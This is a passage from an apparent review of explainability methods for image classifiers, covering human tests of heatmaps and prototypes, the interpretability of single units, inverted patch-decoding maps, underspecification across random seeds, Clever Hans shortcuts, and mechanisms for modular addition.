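They also fitted the surrogates for beagle and school bus with three different seeds. The teacher was always the same network, so any difference came from the explanation method. To measure the overlap between two surrogates, they divided the area that counted in favour of the class in both by the area that did so in at least one. The average overlap was 0.75 for school bus and 0.55 for beagle, compared with about 0.17 when the two regions came from different photographs.

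For school bus, all three surrogates found nearly the same parts: the roof, the rows of windows, the lower body and the wheels. For beagle, they divided the dog differently. One seed produced a muzzle group that another did not, and the third produced a group unique to it that included specks of grass. All three still agreed with the teacher at least 98.8 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the first beagle card might conclude that the network relies on the muzzle, but a different seed would have given an equally good imitation without a muzzle group.

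## Testing explanations on people

Tredowicz and colleagues tested their scorecards on 30 people and found that an explanation can match a network's answers on almost every ordinary photograph and still leave readers unable to predict those answers. Most explanation methods have never been tested on people. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, cite an estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI include such a test. The tasks people are given vary widely between the existing tests, and nearly all of these tests reduce the classifier to a few classes.

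### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, count an explanation as useful if it helps people predict the classifier's output on new images. It doesn't matter whether the output is correct, so a person who foresees a mistake gets credit for it. Participants first study K images together with the classifier's predictions and the explanations. They then predict its output on other images, without explanations. The score is

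Utility-K = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without explanations)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Hiding them during the test is important because otherwise a "heatmap" that highlighted the left half of the image for one class and the right half for the other would give away every answer, even though nobody would learn from it how the classifier works.

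Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 in each of three tasks passed the quality checks. Each person completed three sessions, each with five training images and seven test images, and the overall utility is in effect an average over the sessions. Each participant saw maps from one of six heatmap methods, control maps that marked eye-catching regions without using the classifier, or no maps. Colin and colleagues included the control maps in case any coloured map makes people pay more attention.

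The first task used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, two classes that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses. In the two animal tasks the network was wrong about half of the images, so people who relied on their own knowledge of animals would do no better than chance. The accuracies in the table are averages over the three sessions.

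| Task | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with Grad-CAM | Utility of Grad-CAM | Utility of SmoothGrad | Utility of control maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for exposing the snow. On the leaves, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient map were significantly better than no maps, but Grad-CAM's advantage was not statistically significant. On the foxes, no method beat the baseline. The differences between the groups there could easily be chance, so the 0.90 is evidence that Grad-CAM failed to help, but not good evidence that it misleads people.

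Utility is a ratio, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. People who saw no maps were right about 75.2 per cent of the leaves, so perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM scored on the huskies. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), instead defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 20.9 points on the huskies and 7.4 on the leaves, and lowered it by 6.3 on the foxes. The choice of formula would matter much more with many classes. Someone guessing among 1,000 classes is right 0.1 per cent of the time, so an explanation that raised this to 1 per cent would have a utility of 10 as a ratio but less than one point as a difference.

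### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Colin and colleagues tried to find out why heatmaps failed on the fox task. They first suspected that the maps were less faithful there, and measured faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how far the class's score fell. Neither faithfulness nor the maps' visual complexity explained the failure. Across the other two tasks, the more faithful methods were if anything slightly less useful.

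The similarity of the highlighted regions predicted a method's usefulness better. Colin and colleagues compared the regions that each method highlighted for the two classes, using an automatic measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more similar the regions were, the less useful the method was. On the foxes, the regions were very similar for every method.

Their explanation is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For the husky network, the location is nearly enough, because anyone who sees the map highlight snow can guess the rule. But if a network separates two kinds of fox by their ears, the maps for both classes mark the ears, and the reader still doesn't know whether the network uses their size, shape or colour. A contrastive map would have the same limitation, because it too could only mark the ears.

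The evidence for this account is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways. The fox task, for instance, was built around the mistakes of an accurate network, which may follow no simple rule. A direct test would give people the missing "what" and see whether they do better on the fox task. Concept explanations are the obvious way to supply it, but the ones Ramaswamy and colleagues tested on people were barely better than plain example images.

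### Choosing among four explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They compared two very different kinds of explanation, heatmaps (from Grad-CAM and BagNet) and matched image patches (from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). In their main task, a participant sees a photograph and four explanations, each for a different class, and picks the one for the true class. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. For the heatmap methods, the four classes are the network's top four, or its top three and the true class. Kim and colleagues left out the class names so that participants would have to use the explanations.

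In a separate task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows the results for both tasks on CUB, in per cent.

| Method | True class picked, network right | True class picked, network wrong | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 | 26.4 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | 45.6 | 32.0 | 75.6 | 57.6 |
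| ProtoPNet | 54.5 | – | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 33.8 | – | 66.0 | 62.8 |

Grad-CAM did best when the network was right, but fell to about chance when the network was wrong, which is when users most need help. On ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, people picked the true class 51.2 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 38.4 per cent with BagNet.

BagNet's result is the more surprising because its maps account exactly for the logits, so the differences between the maps fully determine which class the network chooses. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to identify that class, they only had to find the reddest of four maps. They chose correctly for 50.4 per cent of the bird photographs that the network got right and 30.0 per cent of those it got wrong. The maps for the leading classes apparently looked too similar for people to rank by eye.

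Participants also believed more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. The data don't fully support that interpretation. No group judged predictions without explanations, so some of this trust may come from a general tendency to assume that a computer is right. Still, the explanations did little to protect people against errors. With Grad-CAM, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones.

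ProtoTree scored low even on a heavily shortened task. The full tree had 511 branching points and required up to ten decisions per photograph, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants the network's path through the tree and left them only the last two decisions. This reduced the choice from 200 species to four, but people still picked the right one only a third of the time. They evidently understood how decision trees work, because they answered 86.5 per cent of the practice questions correctly. They had trouble with the prototypes, and their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's.

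At the end of their study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones, such as driving. If people mean what they say, they would accept the loss of up to about three points of accuracy in most of the readable designs.

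### Objections from research on prototypes

Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplifies some explanations to make the task manageable. They consider complexity a flaw in an explanation, so they argue that removing it favours the most complex methods. The objection applies to ProtoTree, whose explanations HIVE shortened.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise other objections to HIVE. Participants give ratings on a graded scale, and they may not agree on what each grade means. HIVE marks prototypes with rectangles, which can include part of the bird when the network responded to the background. It also tests prototypes on bird species that participants don't know. This last objection seems weak, since Kim and colleagues chose birds to stop people from relying on what they know. A more serious objection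 is that HIVE sorts ProtoPNet's prototypes by class and hides their activation values. Without those values, a person can't follow the sum that decides the class.

Davoodi and colleagues ran a test that restored this information. Participants saw the ten prototypes that the photograph activated most, with exact outlines, relative scores and a number standing for each prototype's class. They then guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet, between 85 and 93 per cent for three related designs, and 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

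The 96 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Participants knew from the instructions that the network bases its decision on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, so they could do well by adding up the class numbers without looking at the bird. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the top ten of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. On CUB, the top ten prototypes are enough for only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions.

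In another of their experiments, people judged whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing. They agreed with 40.4 per cent of ProtoPNet's matches and 43.0 per cent of those from TesNet, the best of the methods tested. So people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic almost perfectly and still reject most of the comparisons it uses.

### Can people read single units?

Other experiments test the parts from which explanations are built, without reference to classes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied 767 units, mostly single feature maps, from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new images activated it more. Of the more than 130,000 responses collected, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

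The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newer designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is the network that Summit visualizes. Synthetic images, which an optimizer generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped people less than photographs did for every network.

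People reached even 80 per cent accuracy only when the two new images were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but had a poor idea of how it responds to the rest.

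Testing units on people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating examples, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a new image q to a set of examples. If q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit more and q⁻ the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

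p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4. The bracket is (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.35 − 0.4) = 0.35, which is positive, so the program gives the right image the higher probability. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such questions.

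The scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The program was also used to select units predicted to be especially easy or hard, and a test with 236 new participants confirmed the difference. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. During the training of a ResNet-50, the score peaked after the first pass over the data and then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network learns simple detectors for features such as colour first and later replaces them with more complicated ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers different automatic scores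 for how clear, similar and ambiguous concepts appear to people.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They repeated it but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which convey almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, but people were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating examples to eliminate an answer. If those examples include corn, the new picture of corn is probably the wrong choice. ResNet-50 led the transformer by 83 to 80 per cent in the original results, but after subtracting these baselines the transformer is ahead by roughly 27 points to 23. The automated score also compares images with the weak examples, so it presumably rewards the same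 shortcut.

Their replacement has two tasks, one testing whether people can tell where a feature is active and the other what it represents. Participants see examples of a sparse autoencoder feature, then either click where they expect it to be active in a new image or describe it in their own words. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP. People also agreed less in their descriptions of the general-purpose models' features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both location and agreement, so asking people whether they understand a feature is much less reliable than testing them.

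Across the six transformers in the study, features that were easy to locate also tended to be easy to describe. This is consistent with the result on foxes, because the participants here saw nine images of what activated the feature, while a person reading a heatmap has only the highlighted region as evidence.

### Recent studies with more classes

Tomczyk and colleagues repeated the HIVE tasks in a pilot study with 33 people, again with four candidate bird species. Their classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part of a bird separately, so the evidence credited to the head can't come from the wing. Its explanations are much more faithful than those of ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a transformer. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it is 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT.

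People benefited little from the difference. They picked the true species in 43.4 per cent of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4 per cent with Grad-CAM and 39.4 per cent with ProtoViT, and these gaps could easily be due to chance. Only PDiscoFormer, another part-based network, was clearly worse, at 25.3 per cent. When people judged whether a single prediction was correct, their balanced accuracy was highest with Grad-CAM, at 64.6 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent with IsoPartFormer. With 99 trials per method, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that more faithful explanations aren't necessarily more useful.

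Other recent studies use more classes but don't ask people to choose among all of them. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 participants to name the object in photographs that showed only the highlighted pixels. The photographs came from 150 classes, but each question offered four classes and "not sure". This tests whether a person can recognise the object from those pixels, and a person may recognise a husky by its face whether or not the network does. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) gave 200 people a similar guessing task with four answers per image.

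In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two sets of prototypes fitted a photograph. One set came from the classes that the network had activated most strongly and the other from random classes. People did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, where a random class is usually very different from the correct one, such as a flute when the photograph shows a husky. The task was harder on CUB, where all the classes are birds.

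### From two classes to a thousand

Colin and colleagues used two classes in every task because more would have overloaded the participants. They correctly note that any larger problem can be recast as one class against all the others, but such a test can miss whether people understand how the network separates similar classes. Someone who had mastered one of the beagle scorecards, which fail on similar breeds, would pass a test of "beagle or something else" on random photographs but still couldn't say when the network chooses "beagle" over another hound.

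Small errors also add up when there are many alternatives. Suppose an explanation lets a person rule out any one wrong class with 90 per cent reliability, an excellent result in a two-class test. If the errors are independent, the person rules out all of three wrong classes 73 per cent of the time, and all of nine 39 per cent of the time. With 999 wrong classes, a person with 99.9 per cent reliability per class would still reach the right answer only 37 per cent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and most of the 999 classes are easy to dismiss. But a photograph of a dog could realistically have nine plausible wrong classes, and the person would then get the answer wrong more than half the time.

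Passing a test on huskies and wolves therefore shows that people can use the maps to predict one decision of one network, where the evidence for the two classes lies in visibly different things. Such a test can expose a flaw as serious as reliance on snow, which is useful however many classes there are. But a pass provides very little evidence that people could predict the network's choice between a husky and a malamute. A failure generalizes better, because people who can't tell from the maps which of two foxes the network will choose won't be able to predict its choice when the other 998 classes are also possible.

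Testing every pair of classes is too expensive. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs, which would cost about $25 million for a single method at the $50 per method and task that Colin and colleagues report. The pairs of dog breeds alone would cost $357,000. A random sample of 100 pairs that the network often confuses would cost $5,000 and give a fair estimate of how often the method helps where people need it.

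## How equally accurate networks come to differ

Each test on people concerns one trained network, but training with a different random seed would have produced another network with about the same accuracy. Two such networks can differ in three ways. If they contain the same units in a different order, anyone comparing them should match the units first. If they compute the same outputs but an explanation method gives different results for them, the method needs checking. If they compute different functions that get the same test score, only tests on other images can show which one to trust.

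### The same units in a different order

Suppose network A has only two units before its output layer. Unit 1 responds to pointed ears and unit 2 to a curled tail. The husky logit is 2h₁ + 0.5h₂, and the malamute logit is h₁ + 1.5h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the units' activations. A photograph with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1 gets a husky logit of 6.5 and a malamute logit of 4.5.

Network B contains the same two units in the opposite order. Its activations for the photograph are 1 and 3, its husky logit is 0.5h₁ + 2h₂, and its malamute logit is 1.5h₁ + h₂. The logits are again 6.5 and 4.5. For any other photograph, A and B would also have the same logits and the same gradient map of each logit. But someone who compared unit 1 in A with unit 1 in B would find activations of 3 and 1, and might conclude that B relies less on ears.

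Networks with ReLU units can also differ in scale. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the logits unchanged.

Networks trained from different seeds are almost never exact copies of each other in this sense. But some of their apparent difference may come from order and scale, which don't affect predictions, so a comparison of two networks has to allow for both.

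### Reading class scores off single patches

Two networks can also agree on every output and still give opposite results under the same explanation method. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli show this for patch decoding in *The Explainability Illusion*.

Patch decoding applies a vision transformer's output layer to the token of each image patch. If tᵢ is the token of patch i, after the network's usual normalization step, the patch's score for class c is

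Sᵢ(c) = w_c · tᵢ + b_c

For a photograph of an elephant, the user computes each patch's elephant score and displays the scores as a map. With CLIP, the score is the cosine similarity between the patch's vector and the vector of the sentence "a photo of an elephant". The method is fast because it needs no back-propagation. It comes from research on language models, where the output layer is designed to take individual tokens as input. In most vision transformers, the output layer is applied only to the class token during training, so training does not ensure that the patch scores are meaningful.

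Schaffer and colleagues tested the method on photographs in which people had outlined the object. For each photograph, they averaged the correct class's score separately over the patches inside and outside the outline. They calculated the share of photographs in which the average was higher inside the outline. They call a network aligned if this share is at least two thirds and inverted if it is below one third. Between these thresholds, the map is uninformative about where the object is.

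| Network | Accuracy on these photographs (%) | Object outscores background (% of photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on 1,000 classes only | 91.9 | 98.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on 1,000 classes only with SAM | 92.4 | 6.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6 | 63.5 |
| CLIP-B/16 | – | 2.0 |

ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 have nearly the same accuracy, but their maps are almost always opposite. These two networks also differ in size and training data, so a closer comparison is between the two versions of ViT-B/16 trained on 1,000 classes, which have the same architecture and training images. One was trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and its maps are inverted.

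Of the 25 classifiers in the study, 19 were aligned, two were uninformative and four were inverted. All 41 models that learn from pairs of images and texts, as CLIP does, were inverted. Differences in token length don't cause the inversion, because DeiT-S/16 scored 1.3 per cent when Schaffer and colleagues compared only the tokens' directions. The inversion also doesn't depend on which of the last two layers is used.

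A single network can also behave differently for different classes. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the maps were inverted for animals and uninformative for everything else. In the last layer, they were uninformative for animals and aligned for everything else. A user who checked the last layer's maps only on buses and chairs would therefore be wrong to trust its maps of huskies.

An inverted map is easy to misread. For a husky in snow, it would highlight the snow, as a correct heatmap would for a network that classifies huskies by their background. A user could therefore report a serious flaw that the network doesn't have.

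### What decides the kind of map

To find out what makes a map aligned or inverted, Schaffer and colleagues trained several hundred small transformers on artificial images. Each image is 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8-by-8 "object" at a random position. In the classification task, the object's pixels come from one of 10 or 20 distributions, one per class. In the other task, the network matches each object with a vector that stands in for a caption.

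The most important factor was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied less than the background, inverted when it varied more, and uninformative when the two varied by similar amounts. The matching networks were instead mostly inverted when the object varied much less or much more than the background, and aligned when the two varied by similar amounts.

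The pattern for classifiers was sharper with 10 classes than with 20. The kind of map may become harder to predict as classes are added, but two class counts are too few to say what happens at 1,000. Clear patterns don't seem to disappear, since 23 of the 25 pretrained ImageNet classifiers were clearly aligned or inverted.

These tendencies did not determine the outcome of an individual training run. In one matching task, three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one uninformative network. In another, where networks are usually aligned, one of three seeds produced an inverted network. Classifiers varied less between seeds. In one task where they are usually aligned, one seed produced maps that were at least partly inverted, and in another task the seed affected which classes had inverted maps. The evidence that the seed alone can completely reverse a map therefore comes from small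 matching networks. The study did not retrain any of the ImageNet classifiers with a new seed.

### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

The trained networks have similar accuracy but don't compute exactly the same function, so Schaffer and colleagues also built a toy transformer whose outputs stay the same while its patch scores change.

An image in the toy problem is a row of N numbers. One position, chosen at random, holds an object, and the others hold background noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An object of class i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The evidence for class i at a position with value z is

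eᵢ(z) = exp(z²/2σ² − (z − μᵢ)²/2σᵢ²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is how many times more probable the value is if it belongs to an object of class i than if it is background. The classifier isn't given the object's position, so the optimal classifier sums this quantity over all positions to get vᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the optimal logit is log vᵢ + βᵢ, where βᵢ depends only on σᵢ and on how common the class is.

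The toy transformer computes this logit in three steps.

1. Each patch token contains a constant 1 and the patch's evidence for every class. The class token contains a 1 followed by zeros.
2. One attention layer gives equal weight to all tokens, so it adds the same vector to each. This vector is the sum of all the tokens multiplied by a number α. The class token's entry for class i becomes αvᵢ, and a patch's entry becomes eᵢ + αvᵢ.
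3. The output layer divides each entry by α, takes the logarithm and adds βᵢ.

For the class token, α cancels and the result is the optimal logit. For a patch, the result is

log(vᵢ + eᵢ/α) + βᵢ

The free parameter α therefore affects only the patch scores. Patches with more evidence for the class get higher scores if α is positive and lower scores if it is −1 or lower. If α is very large in either direction, eᵢ/α is close to zero and all patches get nearly the same score. Values between −1 and 0 are excluded because they could require the logarithm of a negative number.

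Suppose an image has three patches, with evidence of 6 at the object patch and 1 at each of the two background patches, for a sum of 8. With βᵢ set to zero, the scores are as follows.

| α | Logit from the class token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 | Aligned |
| 1,000 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | Uninformative |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 | Inverted |

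In some images, a background value will look more like the object than the object does, so the theorem is about averages. Its proof compares the object, with value x, to one background patch, with value y. Let D be the difference between their scores, L the ratio of the object's probability density to the background's, and f the background's density. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of D, and this makes the average difference equal to

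½ ∬ f(x) f(y) (L(x) − L(y)) D(x, y) dx dy

L is proportional to the evidence, so D has the same sign as α(L(x) − L(y)). The product inside the integral therefore has the same sign as α times a square. So if the class differs from the background at all, the average difference is positive when α is positive and negative when α ≤ −1.

The three versions have identical logits for every image, so no training loss based on the logits can favour one of them. A gradient map of the logit, or a test that covers parts of the image, would also give the same result for all three. In all three, the evidence is in the patch tokens, and α changes only how the output layer uses it. An inverted patch map therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the background. Anyone using patch decoding should first check it on photographs where the object's position is known, and again after retraining.

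The toy model is far simpler than a real transformer. It has one-dimensional images, a single object patch, one attention layer and hand-chosen weights. Its tokens need at least one more entry than there are classes, which would be 1,001 for ImageNet, but tokens in real transformers often have fewer. Its output layer also contains a logarithm, which real ones lack. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm preserves the predicted class and all three kinds of map but makes the probabilities suboptimal. The theorem shows that an optimal network can have any of the three kinds of map, but it can't be used to predict which one a real network will have.

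### Different functions with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a misleading dataset. If photographs of huskies nearly always contain snow, we would expect every accurate network to learn to rely on the snow. With an underspecified recipe, some networks may rely on it and others may not, and we can't find out which by measuring their accuracy on the held-out data.

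Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 5 days. Early case counts can't distinguish such pairs, but the pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

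For ImageNet, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying the seed and the kind of random starting values. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, severely corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

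| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two of the ResNet-50s picked at random differ by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.7 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the corrupted sets, so using it to pick a network wouldn't help much. Networks that resisted one kind of corruption didn't reliably resist another. Greater scale didn't remove the problem, since the 30 BiT networks varied more than the ResNet-50s on low-contrast images, even though they had all started from the same pretrained network.

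The networks' accuracies on ObjectNet differ by more than they would if errors fell at random among them, although the spread looks small. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, chance alone could explain the spread.

Equally accurate networks also often disagree about individual photographs. On average, two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16.0 per cent of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50.9 per cent of those in ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 6.4 and 25.3 per cent. Two networks as accurate as the ResNet-50s could disagree on at most about 48 per cent of the ordinary photographs. For about one ImageNet photograph in six, no single explanation of the label could apply to both ResNet-50s, because they give the photograph different labels.

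D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical imaging. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied more between seeds than chance would easily explain, but they treat that result as exploratory.

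Fifty seeds are a small sample of the networks the recipe could produce, so the true range of behaviour may be wider. The experiment also measures only how often each network is right, so it doesn't identify the visual cues that make one ResNet-50 better at pixelated images than another.

### Recognizing horses by a tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, identified the cues that two classifiers used in a case where they were equally accurate. They compared the classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 object classes. One was a deep network already trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local patterns in an image by a fixed procedure and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

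The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45 per cent on horses and the deep network 81.60 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above images that don't. LRP heatmaps showed that the deep network relied on the horse and rider. For some images, the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner, where a small text tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed, although researchers had been using the dataset for years.

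Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

Only a fifth of the photographs have the tag, so the tag alone can't account for a score of 80 per cent. To look for other cues, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps from all the horse photographs. The groups showed four strategies. One used the horse and rider, one used the hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions, and two used the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

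The deep network had a flaw too. It needed square images, so the program filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes these strips were usually plain blue, and the network learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. Sorting the heatmaps into groups revealed this, which inspecting them by hand had not.

The two classifiers differ in much more than their random seed. Over all 20 classes, the deep network was clearly better, with a mean average precision of 72.12 per cent against 59.99 for the Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. It describes separate areas of the image separately, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use. The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, so it had good detectors for the animals.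 The example shows that two classifiers can score equally on a class while using different evidence, but not how often two networks trained with the same recipe and different seeds differ this much.

### When the seed decides whether a rule is general

A study of a task with only two classes bears more directly on the effect of seeds. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell whether two objects in an image are identical. They used four kinds of object: black squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. The researchers trained each network on one kind and tested it on new objects of all four. For each design, they trained five networks with different seeds.

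CLIP's transformer image network did best after training on squiggles, with a median accuracy of 99.6 per cent on new squiggles, 97.7 on characters, 99.1 on shapes and 96.7 on photographs. A network with these scores seems to have learned a general rule for "same". But only four of the five seeds did this well, and the fifth was substantially less accurate on the new kinds of object. When CLIP's convolutional network was trained on characters, two of the five seeds were much less accurate than the others. No other design showed such a split. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to show that a single successful run can't be assumed to be typical.

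The choice of training objects had a larger effect than the seed. After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer was 100 per cent accurate on new coloured shapes but only 50.0 per cent accurate on squiggles, which is no better than guessing. Different shapes in the training images always differed in colour, texture and outline, so a network could succeed equally well by comparing any one of these. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that transformers generally compare colour or texture, and learn to compare shape only when the training objects have neither.

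Several rules fitted the training data here, but networks trained from different seeds did not split between general and narrow rules as they had with squiggles. Agreement between retrained networks therefore does not prove that the data require the rule they learned. The architecture or the earlier training may push every network towards the same rule.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is a useful small example of classification with many classes because, unlike with photographs, researchers can check a network on every possible input and write down the procedure it should follow. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and must return their sum, starting again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59 classes and 3,481 possible inputs.

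In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and found two procedures among networks with perfect accuracy. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, like the 12 hours on a clock face.

The clock procedure, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network has only the sine and cosine of each angle, so it uses identities such as

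cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This requires multiplying values from the two inputs. Attention makes such multiplication possible.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. If their angles are x and y, the midpoint is

cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The midpoint of 10 and 3 is a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle gives the same answer whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on.

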